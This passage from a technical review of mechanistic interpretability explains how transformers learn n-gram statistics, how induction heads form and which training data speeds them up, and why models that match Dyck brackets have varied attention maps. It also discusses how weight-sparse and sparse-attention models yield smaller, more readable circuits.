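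These figures are high partly because the rule is chosen after the transformer's prediction is known. With several hundred rules to choose from, some will agree by luck. Nguyen therefore calls the rules descriptions of the predictions, not explanations. Backoff fixes its rule in advance, so its 56.7% and 43.9% better indicate how well simple counts can forecast a transformer's predictions. It would help to know how often the same number of rules, built from unrelated text, would agree with the transformer.

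A rule can also agree with the model on the top token but differ in the other probabilities. Nguyen measured these differences with the variational distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities that don't overlap. Even the best rule's probabilities were an average distance of 0.274 from the model's on TinyStories and 0.388 on Wikipedia, so on average more than a quarter of the rule's probability would have to move to other tokens to match the model.

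In one story, the transformer and the closest rule both predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to". The rule kept the preceding full stop and "loved to", but replaced "Roxy" with a wildcard. The story soon continued with "She climbed". After "She", the transformer's top prediction was "would", while the closest rule correctly predicted "climb", the beginning of "climbed".

The rules use only the last seven tokens, and their counts come only from the training text, so they don't capture most of what an induction head does, such as continuing an unfamiliar name from earlier in the prompt. They also match literal tokens, and Nguyen notes that responding to a request for a rhyming poem about mathematics requires much more than that.

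Transformers don't simply store a table of counts. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) trained them on artificial n-gram models with arbitrary next-token probabilities, and they did worse than count-based methods. Earlier work had proved that a transformer can represent any n-gram model, so the difficulty is in learning one. In natural text, similar contexts tend to have similar continuations, which probably gives transformers an easier pattern to learn.

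Nguyen's results on repeated training runs fit this. Nguyen trained five transformers on the same stories in different orders. When all five made similar predictions for a context, some rule's predictions were usually close to theirs, even if the context was rare in the training text. A context's high count in the training text was, by itself, a less reliable sign that a rule would match the models.

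### Three statistics in the earliest weights

Word counts also appear directly in a transformer's weights. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) worked out how gradient descent changes the weights in the first steps of training, when they are still close to zero. They analyzed transformers with attention but no MLPs, trained on ordinary text, and found that three statistics of the text almost completely determine the weights at this stage.

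The bigram statistic measures which tokens follow which. For tokens $i$ and $j$ it is

$$B_{ij}=P(i)\,P(j\mid i)-\frac{P(i)}{|V|}$$

where $P(i)$ is the frequency of $i$, $P(j\mid i)$ is how often $j$ comes directly after it, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The last term subtracts the value we would get if every token were equally likely to come next.

The interchangeability statistic, $B^{\top}B$, is large for two tokens that tend to follow the same tokens. Suppose the pairs below make up these shares of all neighbouring pairs in a text.

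| Pair | Share |
|---|---|
| red car | 0.02 |
| red truck | 0.02 |
| the car | 0.05 |
| the truck | 0.03 |
| the fish | 0.01 |
| she ran | 0.02 |

If we ignore the small subtracted term, the value for "car" and "truck" is $0.02\times0.02+0.05\times0.03=0.0019$, because both follow "red" and "the". "Car" and "fish" share only "the", which gives $0.05\times0.01=0.0005$. "Car" and "ran" share no preceding word, so their value is 0. The statistic therefore links "car" with "truck" even though they never appear side by side.

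The context statistic, $\Phi$, measures which tokens appear anywhere before a given token in a text. In "the pond has many fish", "pond" is one of the four tokens before "fish", so the pair gets a share of 1/4 at that position. The statistic averages these shares over all positions and texts and subtracts a baseline for each earlier token.

In TinyStories, the bigram statistic links "red" to "truck" and "balloon", and the context statistic links "fish" to "pond" and "lake". The interchangeability statistic links "happy" to "excited" but also to "sad", so it captures a word's role in a sentence better than it captures the word's meaning.

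After $s$ steps of training with learning rate $\eta$, the weights are approximately

$$W_U\approx s\eta\,B,\qquad W_{OV}\approx\binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\Phi^{\top}B^{\top},\qquad W_{QK}\approx\left(3\binom{s}{4}+2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4\,Q$$

Here $W_U$ converts the residual stream into predictions, $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$ are the OV and QK circuits, and $Q$ combines all three statistics. After four steps at a learning rate of 0.005, the coefficients of the statistics are 0.02, 0.00015 and about $7 \times 10^{-9}$. The model therefore learns which token follows which before it learns where to attend.

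The formulas follow this order because the weights depend on one another. A head's output has no effect until $W_U$ turns it into a prediction, and changing where the head attends changes that output only if the head writes something different for different tokens. Training can therefore start to shape $W_{QK}$ only after the other matrices have moved away from zero.

In "the pond has many fish", the model predicts "fish" at "many", and "pond" is a useful clue. Training therefore increases the attention that "many" gives to "pond". But $Q$ averages this effect over the whole training text, so at this stage a high weight from "many" to "pond" would mean that "pond" usually helps predict what follows "many", whether or not it helps in the current sentence.

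For a three-layer model trained on 200-token texts with a learning rate of 0.005, the proof's conditions hold for only about five steps. Im and colleagues tested the formulas over much longer training on TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At the same learning rate, the cosine similarity between the actual and predicted weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 epochs (passes through the data). At a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and still above 0.7 after 100.

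By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, which a model gets by guessing evenly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, which means it gives the correct word a probability of about 1 in 210. That's a large improvement, but the model is still far from writing fluently, so even the longest test mostly covers early learning.

Im and colleagues also tested the formulas on Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model with MLPs and many heads per layer. They couldn't compare the matrices directly, so they fed the model one token at a time and checked which tokens its layers treated as similar. Early in training, the results closely matched the formulas in nearly every layer, though not for attention in the first layer. The weights later drifted from the formulas, starting in the earlier layers. The researchers also examined heads separately in three layers, and the heads in the middle one of the three began to differ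 from one another first.

The test shows that the three statistics are a good starting point for a real model, but it can't show everything the heads learn. For example, a previous-token head attends by position, which a comparison of token pairs would miss.

### From single tokens to pairs

Nguyen found a similar progression from simple to complex patterns in the TinyStories model's predictions. Early in training, the predictions became more similar to those of rules that use only a few tokens. Later, they became less similar to those of rules that use four tokens or fewer, but continued to become more similar to those of rules that use six or seven.

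Nguyen trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the same stories ten times, until it began to memorise them. Its predictions then got worse when it was given only the last few tokens, even on the training stories. Nguyen suggests stopping training when this happens, which would avoid having to set aside text for testing.

Natural text has too many patterns for researchers to isolate one change easily. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) instead used Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Their sequences mostly had two or three different tokens. They drew new random probabilities for each sequence, so a model couldn't memorise them and had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

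Suppose the sequence so far is A B B A B B A B B A. Six of the ten tokens are B, so a strategy based on single tokens gives B a probability of about 0.6. A better strategy looks only at what followed A, which was B all three times. If every set of probabilities was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is

$$\frac{c+1}{N+k}=\frac{3+1}{3+2}=0.8$$

where $c$ is how often B followed A, $N$ is how often anything followed A, and $k$ is the number of different tokens.

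A transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs began by giving every token the same probability. It quickly learned the single-token strategy, then improved little for a long time. Its loss suddenly dropped again when it switched to counting pairs, and its predictions became close to the best possible. A one-layer model never made this switch.

The attention maps were even at first, but by the end they showed that the two layers had formed the induction circuit. In the example, the last A would give about a third of its attention to each B that had followed an A. Any other token that had followed an A would also get a share, so the head's output reflects the observed proportions. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head.

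The single-token strategy seems to delay the better strategy of counting pairs. Models trained on chains where single-token counts were useless learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original chains. In a simplified model, the second layer has to start looking for matches before the first layer gets a clear signal to look one token back. Im and colleagues' formulas contain a similar dependence, in which attention develops only after the matrices that use its output.

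Training also produced an attention pattern with no apparent purpose. Shortly before the switch, the first layer began to favour tokens an odd number of places back, although only the previous token is useful. The mathematics of the simplified model predicts this as a side effect of gradient descent. So a regular pattern in an attention map may not help the model, at least during training.

Edelman and colleagues also trained models on sequences in which each token depends on the previous two. With three heads per layer, the models learned single-token, pair and triple statistics in turn. Models with one head per layer did no better than predicting from pair statistics.

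*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this work assumes unlimited data and doesn't test what happens when the mix of chains changes. A model that always sees new chains has nothing to memorise. Real text repeats many facts, so a model can often store an answer in its weights instead of finding it in the prompt.

### Bursty data

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, had already studied which kinds of data favour each approach. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. They gave a transformer eight labelled drawings, then a ninth that it had to label.

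Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could memorise it. But some of the sequences were bursty, meaning that the final character also appeared three times among the eight examples. In those sequences, the transformer could look back and copy the label. (A second character also appeared three times, so simply choosing the most common label wouldn't work.)

Afterwards, the researchers tested the two abilities separately. To test in-context learning, they used new characters with randomly assigned labels, so the transformer could find the labels only in the examples. To test its memory of labels, they used familiar characters that didn't appear among the examples.

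As the share of bursty sequences rose, in-context learning improved and memorisation got worse. Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, because each character became rarer and harder to memorise. In-context learning also improved when a character's label could change from one sequence to the next, or when its drawings varied more. In some runs, the transformer first learned to use the examples and later lost some of this ability as it memorised more labels.

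Language models need both to memorise and to use examples they are given. The transformer did both well when character frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with an exponent near 1, in which the tenth most common character appears about a tenth as often as the most common. Word frequencies in many languages follow a similar distribution. The transformer memorised the common characters and used the examples for new ones, but it never memorised the rare ones. Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same data, didn't learn to use the examples, so the architecture matters as well.

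Text is bursty in much the same way. A rare name that appears once in an article is likely to appear again, so looking back at earlier text helps a model predict what comes next. But the experiment measured accuracy on images, and it didn't identify the attention heads involved or test which parts of real training text encourage them to form.

### Influence functions for a single head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced individual attention heads back to samples of ordinary training text. The paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses influence functions. These estimate how some property of a model would change if training gave one sample slightly more weight:

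$$I(z)=-\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $f$ is the property, $L(z)$ is the loss on sample $z$, and $\theta$ is the parameter vector. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

Suppose the model has only one parameter. As it increases, $f$ rises at a rate of 2 and the loss on the sample falls at a rate of 3. If $H$ is 4, the influence is $-2\times\frac14\times(-3)=1.5$. It is positive because training on this sample raises the parameter, which increases $f$.

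Influence functions usually cover all of a model's parameters, and $f is usually the model's loss on a test example. Chen and colleagues include only the parameters of one head and choose an $f$ that measures how well the head performs its task. For an induction head, $f$ is how much the head's output raises the score of the correct token in repeated random sequences. For a previous-token head, $f$ is the head's average attention weight on the previous token.

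The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but these heads form while the loss is still falling. The researchers also have to approximate $H$, which is too large to invert exactly in a big model. The scores are therefore best read as guesses about which samples matter, and retraining the model is the real test of those guesses.

### Deleting and duplicating training samples

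Chen and colleagues retrained four models from the Pythia family, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. For the smallest, they scored all 1,024,000 samples from training steps 1,000 to 1,999, when its main induction head formed. They then repeated the training with the same settings and random seed, but either ignored the 100,000 highest-scoring samples or added copies of them. As a control, they did the same with random samples.

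Deleting the high-scoring samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of randomly chosen samples had little effect. The results for previous-token heads were similar. The paper says these interventions involved at most 10% of the samples, but its listed settings for duplication in the largest model come to about 12%.

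The induction heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers deleted or duplicated the chosen samples. So these samples affect how fast an induction head forms, but not whether it forms. The paper calls them necessary for the circuit's development, which is too strong.

Many of the highest-scoring samples were repetitive, including XML files that repeated the same tags and encoded data, LaTeX documents, database records and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Such text would plausibly help, since a head that copies what followed the last "Ac" immediately predicts it better. Someone cleaning a training set would probably discard much of this text as junk.

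Repetition doesn't explain the whole effect. Chen and colleagues built a control set that had the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the high-scoring samples and matched them in subject area and entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Adding this set helped less than adding the high-scoring samples. Samples selected only by where the head attends were also less useful than samples selected by what it writes, which suggests that the OV circuit's training matters too.

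Samples that scored high for one induction head usually helped the others too. Their estimated influence on other induction heads was about ten times their influence on most unrelated heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, though, the same data strengthened some induction heads and weakened others.

### Why the heads form suddenly

The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Yet the induction head in the smallest model continued to develop even when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples during part of training.

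These findings can both be true because the researchers chose the 95% at random, so the remaining 5% should have contained about the same proportion of high-scoring samples as before. About 51 of the 1,024 samples in each training step were left, which was apparently enough to keep updating the head in the right direction. Removing the most influential 95% would be a much harder test.

The high-scoring samples were spread evenly through the training period, so a sudden supply of useful text can't explain why induction heads appear so abruptly. When Chen and colleagues replaced the high-scoring samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from earlier or later, these also worked, and all did better than random samples. The researchers conclude that progress accumulates steadily until the head rapidly becomes effective, and that repetitive text makes this happen sooner. Edelman and colleagues'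 experiments show how the rapid change can happen even when the data stays the same, because one layer may have to improve before the other gets a useful signal.

### Synthetic data

If repetitive structure helps induction heads form, text written to have that structure should help too. Chen and colleagues took the 2,000 highest-scoring samples for the 14-million-parameter model and used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to describe the patterns in them and write programs to generate more such text. This produced about 900 distinct patterns. They added 100,000 generated samples to the smallest model's training data and between 10,000 and 20,000 to the others'. The table gives the induction head's prefix-matching score at the end of the period studied.

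| Parameters | Ordinary training | With synthetic data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 | 0.053 (12.3%) |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | 0.051 (10.8%) |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | 0.048 (15.8%) |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | 0.050 (9.8%) |
| 160 million, with patterns from its own high-scoring samples | 0.508 | 0.521 | 0.013 (2.6%) |

The heads eventually reach similar strength, so these gains are probably temporary. Surprisingly, patterns from the smallest model helped the largest model more than its own patterns did. If this result holds, the method would need less compute, but a single comparison isn't enough to establish it.

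In the smallest model, synthetic samples worked better than natural high-scoring ones when the researchers added 50,000 or fewer. With 100,000, the natural samples worked better, probably because the synthetic ones had become too repetitive even for this purpose. Adding high-scoring data did not noticeably harm general language modelling or recall of facts.

### The parallel change in in-context learning

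Deleting or duplicating the high-scoring samples also changed in-context learning. Chen and colleagues measured this by comparing losses early and late in the context, nearly as Olsson and colleagues had done. The later predictions improved sooner when induction heads formed sooner, and deletion that held back the heads also held back this improvement.

The paper calls this causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. It is stronger evidence than seeing the two emerge at the same time in an ordinary training run, but the intervention acts on the heads only through the training data. The extra XML and LaTeX may also teach other parts of the model to use repeated text. The researchers acknowledge that such confounders are possible. A better test would add the same samples while preventing induction heads from forming, then check whether in-context learning still improved.

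The result also concerns only how much the loss falls over the course of a text. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in larger models, removing induction heads affects this measure much more than it affects few-shot accuracy, so adding repetitive data may not make a model better at learning new tasks from examples.

### Indirect effects and larger models

The influence scores measure only a sample's direct effect on the chosen head. An induction head depends on a previous-token head, so a sample that strengthens the previous-token head can help the induction head without getting a high score. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole path, but concluded this would make it hard to tell which head a sample was affecting. The retraining experiments include indirect effects, but only for samples selected using the direct scores.

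The experiments also cover a small part of training. Each set of scores comes from between 700 and 1,200 steps, less than 1% of the 143,000 steps in a full Pythia run. That is a reasonable choice for induction heads, which form early, but the experiments don't show whether the method would work for abilities that develop slowly.

Retraining experiments have tested the method only on models with up to 160 million parameters. Chen and colleagues computed scores for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and inspected the highest-scoring samples. These included lists of television episodes, tables of monthly figures and variations on the phrase "chewable tablets". The samples often repeated a format, with different words or numbers in the same places. Induction heads in larger models may learn to continue these looser patterns, but showing that would require deleting the samples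 and retraining the models.

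## Matching brackets: one skill, many attention patterns

A language model that writes code has to close brackets in the right order. Researchers know a complete and correct procedure for this skill, unlike for the word statistics that models learn from natural text. They can train many models on brackets alone and check whether the attention maps resemble that procedure.

### A bracket language and its stack

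A Dyck language consists of all sequences in which every bracket closes properly. With round and curly brackets, "({})" belongs to the language, but "({)}" doesn't, because the round bracket closes while the curly one inside it is still open.

To check a sequence by hand, one can keep a stack. Each opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and each closing bracket removes the top one, which must be of the same type. The depth is the number of brackets on the stack.

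| Bracket read | Stack afterwards | Depth | Closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | 1 | ) |
| { | ( { | 2 | } |
| } | ( | 1 | ) |
| ) | empty | 0 | none |

In a bounded Dyck language, the depth can't exceed a fixed limit. The next bracket must be an opening bracket at depth 0 and a closing bracket at the limit. At any other depth it can be either. A closing bracket must always match the type of the most recent unclosed bracket, which is at the top of the stack.

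This suggests that an attention head might attend from each position to the last opening bracket that is still unmatched. Earlier researchers had seen such stack-like attention maps in trained transformers and had worked out by hand how to build one. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether a transformer needs such a map and whether training usually produces one.

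### The balance condition

The main theorem concerns two-layer transformers. It assumes that the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. A less restricted first layer would only allow more solutions.

The argument starts from the fact that a matched pair has no effect on what may come next. After "(", the only legal closing bracket is ")", and the same is true after "({}" or after "(" followed by a thousand copies of "{}". The second layer's head therefore has to ignore matched pairs, and it can do so by making their contributions cancel. Let $s_o$ and $s_c$ be the attention scores of the opening and closing brackets of a pair, and $v_o$ and $v_c$ their values. They cancel if

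$$e^{s_o}v_o+e^{s_c}v_c=0$$

(The softmax divides both terms by the same total, so we can leave it out.)

The values are the same whichever later position attends to the pair. For the pair to cancel every time, the difference $s_o-s_c$ must therefore also be the same for every closing bracket at which the model makes a prediction. If $x_o$ and $x_c$ are the first layer's vectors for the pair, and $x_q$ and $x_{q'}$ its vectors for any two such closing brackets, this means

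$$(x_q-x_{q'})\,W_QW_K^{\top}\,(x_o-x_c)^{\top}=0$$

Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They prove that a model that predicts optimally at every length must satisfy it, provided that normalization doesn't erase any bracket's value. If the contributions of a matched pair didn't cancel, enough copies of the pair would swamp the contribution of the unmatched bracket, and the model could no longer tell which type to close. Conversely, if the condition holds and the first layer's vectors are suitably independent, some choice of values and MLP makes the model optimal.

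The condition barely restricts the attention weights. Suppose a model has read "({}". Let $p$ be the value of "(" and $r$ the value of "{", and let the start marker have a value of zero. The table shows three heads that satisfy the condition.

| Head | Start | ( | { | } | Value of "}" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends evenly | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | $-r$ | $0.25\,p$ |
| Favours opening brackets | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | $-3r$ | $0.375\,p$ |
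| Favours curly brackets | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.476 | 0.476 | $-r$ | $0.024\,p$ |

Each output is a multiple of $p$, and normalization scales all three to the same length, so the MLP receives the same information and can predict ")". The third head gives 95% of its attention to "{" and "}", which don't affect the answer. Measuring the length of each contribution, which helped with attention sinks, would not help here, because the contributions of these two brackets are both long and cancel only when added.

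Evenly spread attention is enough to generate the whole language, at any length, if the text begins with a start marker. Without the marker, "(" and "((" would give the same average, so the model couldn't distinguish them. Wen and colleagues confirmed this by training models with attention fixed to be evenly spread, and these reached more than 99% accuracy.

They also prove an approximate version for sequences of a fixed length $N$, where the leftover effect of a pair is at most proportional to $1/N$. But the proof assumes a loss extremely close to the best possible. With two bracket types and even odds of opening or closing, the permitted error shrinks sixteenfold with each additional bracket. Ordinary training can't meet that assumption, so finding out what trained models do requires experiments.

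### What training produced

Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and nesting at most four deep. Every model chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time. Most of the second-layer attention maps did not look like a stack, and they varied with the learning rate, the position information and the random starting point of training.

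To measure the variation, the researchers trained each design from 40 starting points and compared the models' attention maps on a sequence of 16 brackets. They summed the squared differences between the weights of two maps and averaged the sums over pairs of models. The average was 2.20 for models with position information, 2.27 for models without it, and 2.85 for completely random maps. Models that did the task about equally well therefore had maps that differed nearly as much as random ones.

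The average fell to 0.24 when the researchers supplied the type and depth of each bracket directly, using one particular encoding. So training runs can produce very similar maps when a model has little freedom. But other encodings led to different maps, most of which weren't stack-like either.

The balance condition was more useful than the appearance of the attention maps. On sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, many times longer than any in training, the models did much worse, and those that violated the condition more tended to be less accurate. The researchers then put nested, fully matched brackets in front of a sequence and added a penalty to the training loss for any change in the model's predictions. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long sequences. The measure of violation combines scores and values, so it can't be computed from an attention map alone.

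A readable attention map can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained other transformers to copy a sequence of brackets, and some heads learned to attend only to closing brackets. Copying requires no information from other positions, because the residual path can carry each bracket straight to the output, so the task doesn't need this apparent specialisation.

### Single matrices and whole circuits

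A further theorem concerns a large transformer with random weights that is wider than some target transformer and four times as deep. With high probability, setting some of its weights to zero can turn it into a close approximation of the target. One can also pick two targets that do different things, pick any single matrix in the random transformer, and approximate both targets while keeping that matrix identical in the two results. Someone who inspected only that matrix couldn't tell which of the two models it came from.

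The theorem shows that such pairs of models exist, but not that training produces them. It also rules out less than the paper's title suggests. Even a QK circuit combines two matrices, and the work on induction heads followed information through two layers and tested the result by ablation. Wen and colleagues write that their findings don't contradict such research. In the bracket example, an analysis that compared the values of "{" and "}" as well as the weights would have found the cancellation.

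But a correct account of one trained model may not apply to the next. If 40 training runs produce 40 different attention maps, a circuit traced in one model may be absent from the others. This matters a great deal when researchers study a convenient model in place of the one people use.

Wen and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that suggest how to get more readable solutions. The first disabled heads one at a time and found that the most important head in a layer usually didn't have a readable map. The second continued training with a penalty on the number of heads, and most of the remaining heads had recognisable functions, such as following syntax or attending to rare words. Perhaps a model limited to fewer parts uses them in ways that people can follow.

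### Training a model with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied this kind of pressure to individual weights. At OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code that larger language models had written. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at once.

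With so few weights, a neuron can read from and write to only a few residual stream channels. Spreading one concept over many channels or neurons would use up connections the model needs elsewhere.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They divided the model into nodes, where a node is a neuron, a channel inside a head, or a point where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. They gave each node a switch and trained the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. A node that is switched off stays at its average activation. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 0.86 for the correct token. They measured the size of the resulting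 circuit by counting the nonzero weights, or edges, between the remaining nodes.

### How the sparse model counts brackets

In the bracket task, the model has to end a Python list with one closing bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit with three steps.

First, the embedding of an opening square bracket sets three channels of the residual stream that mark it as one.

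Next, a head in layer 2 combines these channels into a single value, which is high at opening brackets. The head's queries are almost zero and its keys are constant, so it attends evenly to every token so far. It therefore averages that value across those tokens and writes the result to a channel that serves as the model's estimate of depth.

Finally, a head in layer 4 turns the estimate into a decision. It uses the depth channel as its query and has a strong artificial sink. In a flat list, the sink scores much higher than the tokens, so the head writes almost nothing. In a nested list, the tokens score much higher than the sink, so the head writes a signal for two closing brackets.

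An average is a poor substitute for a count, and we can predict particular mistakes from the circuit. In the invented numbers below, the second head switches at an average of 0.07.

| Text | Tokens so far | Opening brackets | Average | Brackets the model closes | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Short nested list | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| Long nested list | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
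| Flat list after a comment with a stray opening bracket | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 1 |

Gao and colleagues found both mistakes that the explanation predicted. They could fool the model with a code comment containing unmatched brackets, and the model failed on long nested lists even before any pruning. Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs is a much harder test of an explanation than matching what the model already does.

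The layer 2 head has nearly the same attention map as the first head in the Dyck example, but the two compute different things. In the Dyck example, a closing bracket cancels its opening bracket, and normalization corrects for the length of the text. The circuit in the sparse model, as described, has no term for closing brackets and no correction for length, so it measures how common opening brackets are, not how many are still open. If the description is complete, a list that was closed earlier in the file should mislead the model much as a stray bracket does.

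Such a simple description took manual work. Gao and colleagues removed layer 3, which repeats and amplifies layer 2's calculation, and rescaled the depth channel to compensate. The final diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but 283 edges connect the circuit's channels to the rest of the network, and the parts left out have another 1,217 edges. The circuit for closing strings is much better isolated, with 9 edges in use out of 41. The researchers think someone could find the string circuit just by following the weights, but probably not the bracket circuit.

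### Smaller circuits and their cost

Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with ordinary weights) that predicted code about equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the model was using them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could each be explained separately, which was not true of dense models.

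The researchers explained only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. Freezing a node at its average is also a lenient test. A stricter test replaces the node's activation with values it took on other texts, and in early experiments this test was much harder for the circuits to pass. More complicated tasks still involved nodes that did several jobs.

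A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. At a fixed size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

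Changes to the architecture can hurt performance less. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the residual stream in two. In one version, the first stream keeps the original token vectors unchanged, and the second collects everything the model computes. Heads take their values only from the first stream, so a weight on a position concerns the word there, which removes one of the main objections to reading attention maps. This raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.66, or about 8% in perplexity. A stricter design, which also stopped heads from mixing information, raised it from 2.42 to 2.62, or about 22% in perplexity. These were small models trained on school materials, and the effect on larger models is unknown.

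### Thinning the attention of an existing model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from a model that someone has already trained. They add a gate to every link between two positions. The gate is open with a probability that depends on the query and key, and a closed gate blocks the link completely:

$$A_{ij}\sim\text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\big),\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

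Here $\sigma$ maps the dot product to a number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the ordinary attention weight. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is under the target and eases when it is over.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Links left open |
|---|---|---|---|
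| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. Draye and colleagues describe this as no loss of performance, though the targets allow perplexity to rise by about 2% and 4%. In a text of 64 tokens, the causal mask allows each head 2,080 links, and thinning to 0.22% leaves about five.

This doesn't mean the original model used hundreds of times more links than it needed. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so an ordinary head counts as linked to every earlier position, including those that add almost nothing. Ordinary heads also have attention sinks, which a head that can close all its gates doesn't need. A fairer baseline would count only the links whose removal changes the original model's output.

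The results on circuits are less open to this objection. In one test, the prompt listed some letters and then repeated them. The thinned GPT-2 needed far fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of its preference for the correct next letter, and those heads showed the induction pattern. Across the tasks, circuits in thinned models had up to 4 times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges.

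*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of sparse attention. Fine-tuning is cheap next to training a weight-sparse model from scratch. The more serious problem is that it changes the model. Draye and colleagues trained the thinned model to match the original's predictions, which keeps its behaviour similar, but it may have moved a job from many heads to a few. In that case the small circuit is a correct explanation of the new model only. (A later section covers attempts to split the heads of an ordinary model into simpler parts without retraining it.)

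### A model with sparse MLPs

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) leaves attention as it is and makes the MLPs sparse. Its main model has five layers and was trained on the children's stories in TinyStories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and only the 8 most active can contribute to its output at each token.

A language model was used to test whether the neurons were readable. For each of 100 neurons, the model wrote a description based on the texts that activated the neuron most, then used that description to guess whether the neuron would be active on other texts. Random guessing would score 0.5.

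| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Sparse MLPs | 0.866 |
| Ordinary MLPs of the same width | 0.667 |
| Ordinary MLPs, narrower, with the same loss | 0.605 |

This kind of readability has a drawback too, because the sparse MLPs were eight times as wide as those of the ordinary model with the same loss.

Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95% of that probability when the researchers set all the others to zero. Some of the eleven responded to single words, others to a character's hunger, and others promoted verbs. On 15 further prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons. These counts include only MLP neurons. The attention heads all stayed in place, so the circuits don't explain how information about Jack's hunger reached the last word. They also can't be compared directly with the circuits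 of Gao and colleagues, who had to account for every channel inside the heads as well.

### Whether a legible model stands in for an ordinary one

People mostly want explanations of ordinary dense models, so the value of an easily understood sparse model depends partly on whether it works the same way. Gao and colleagues report that largely the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models, with about as much agreement as between two dense models trained from different starting points. But similar performance is weak evidence of a similar mechanism, because the models in the Dyck experiments, which also had different starting points, were all accurate and still had very different attention maps.

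The bracket circuit offers a better argument that dense models use a similar mechanism. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, as the researchers had predicted from the sparse model's circuit. That would be a strange coincidence if dense models did nothing similar, but other methods of tracking depth could also get worse as lists grow longer. To settle the question, one could look in a dense model for a head that averages over brackets, check that its output shrinks as the list grows, and restore that output to see whether the mistake disappears.

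Gao and colleagues also tried to link the two kinds of model by training a new sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before every block, bridges translate each model's activations into the other's. The training loss rewards accurate translation. It also rewards good predictions when the first part of the computation runs in one model and the rest in the other.

They then found a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. For a double-quoted string, they changed the channel as if the string were single-quoted. When they translated this change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

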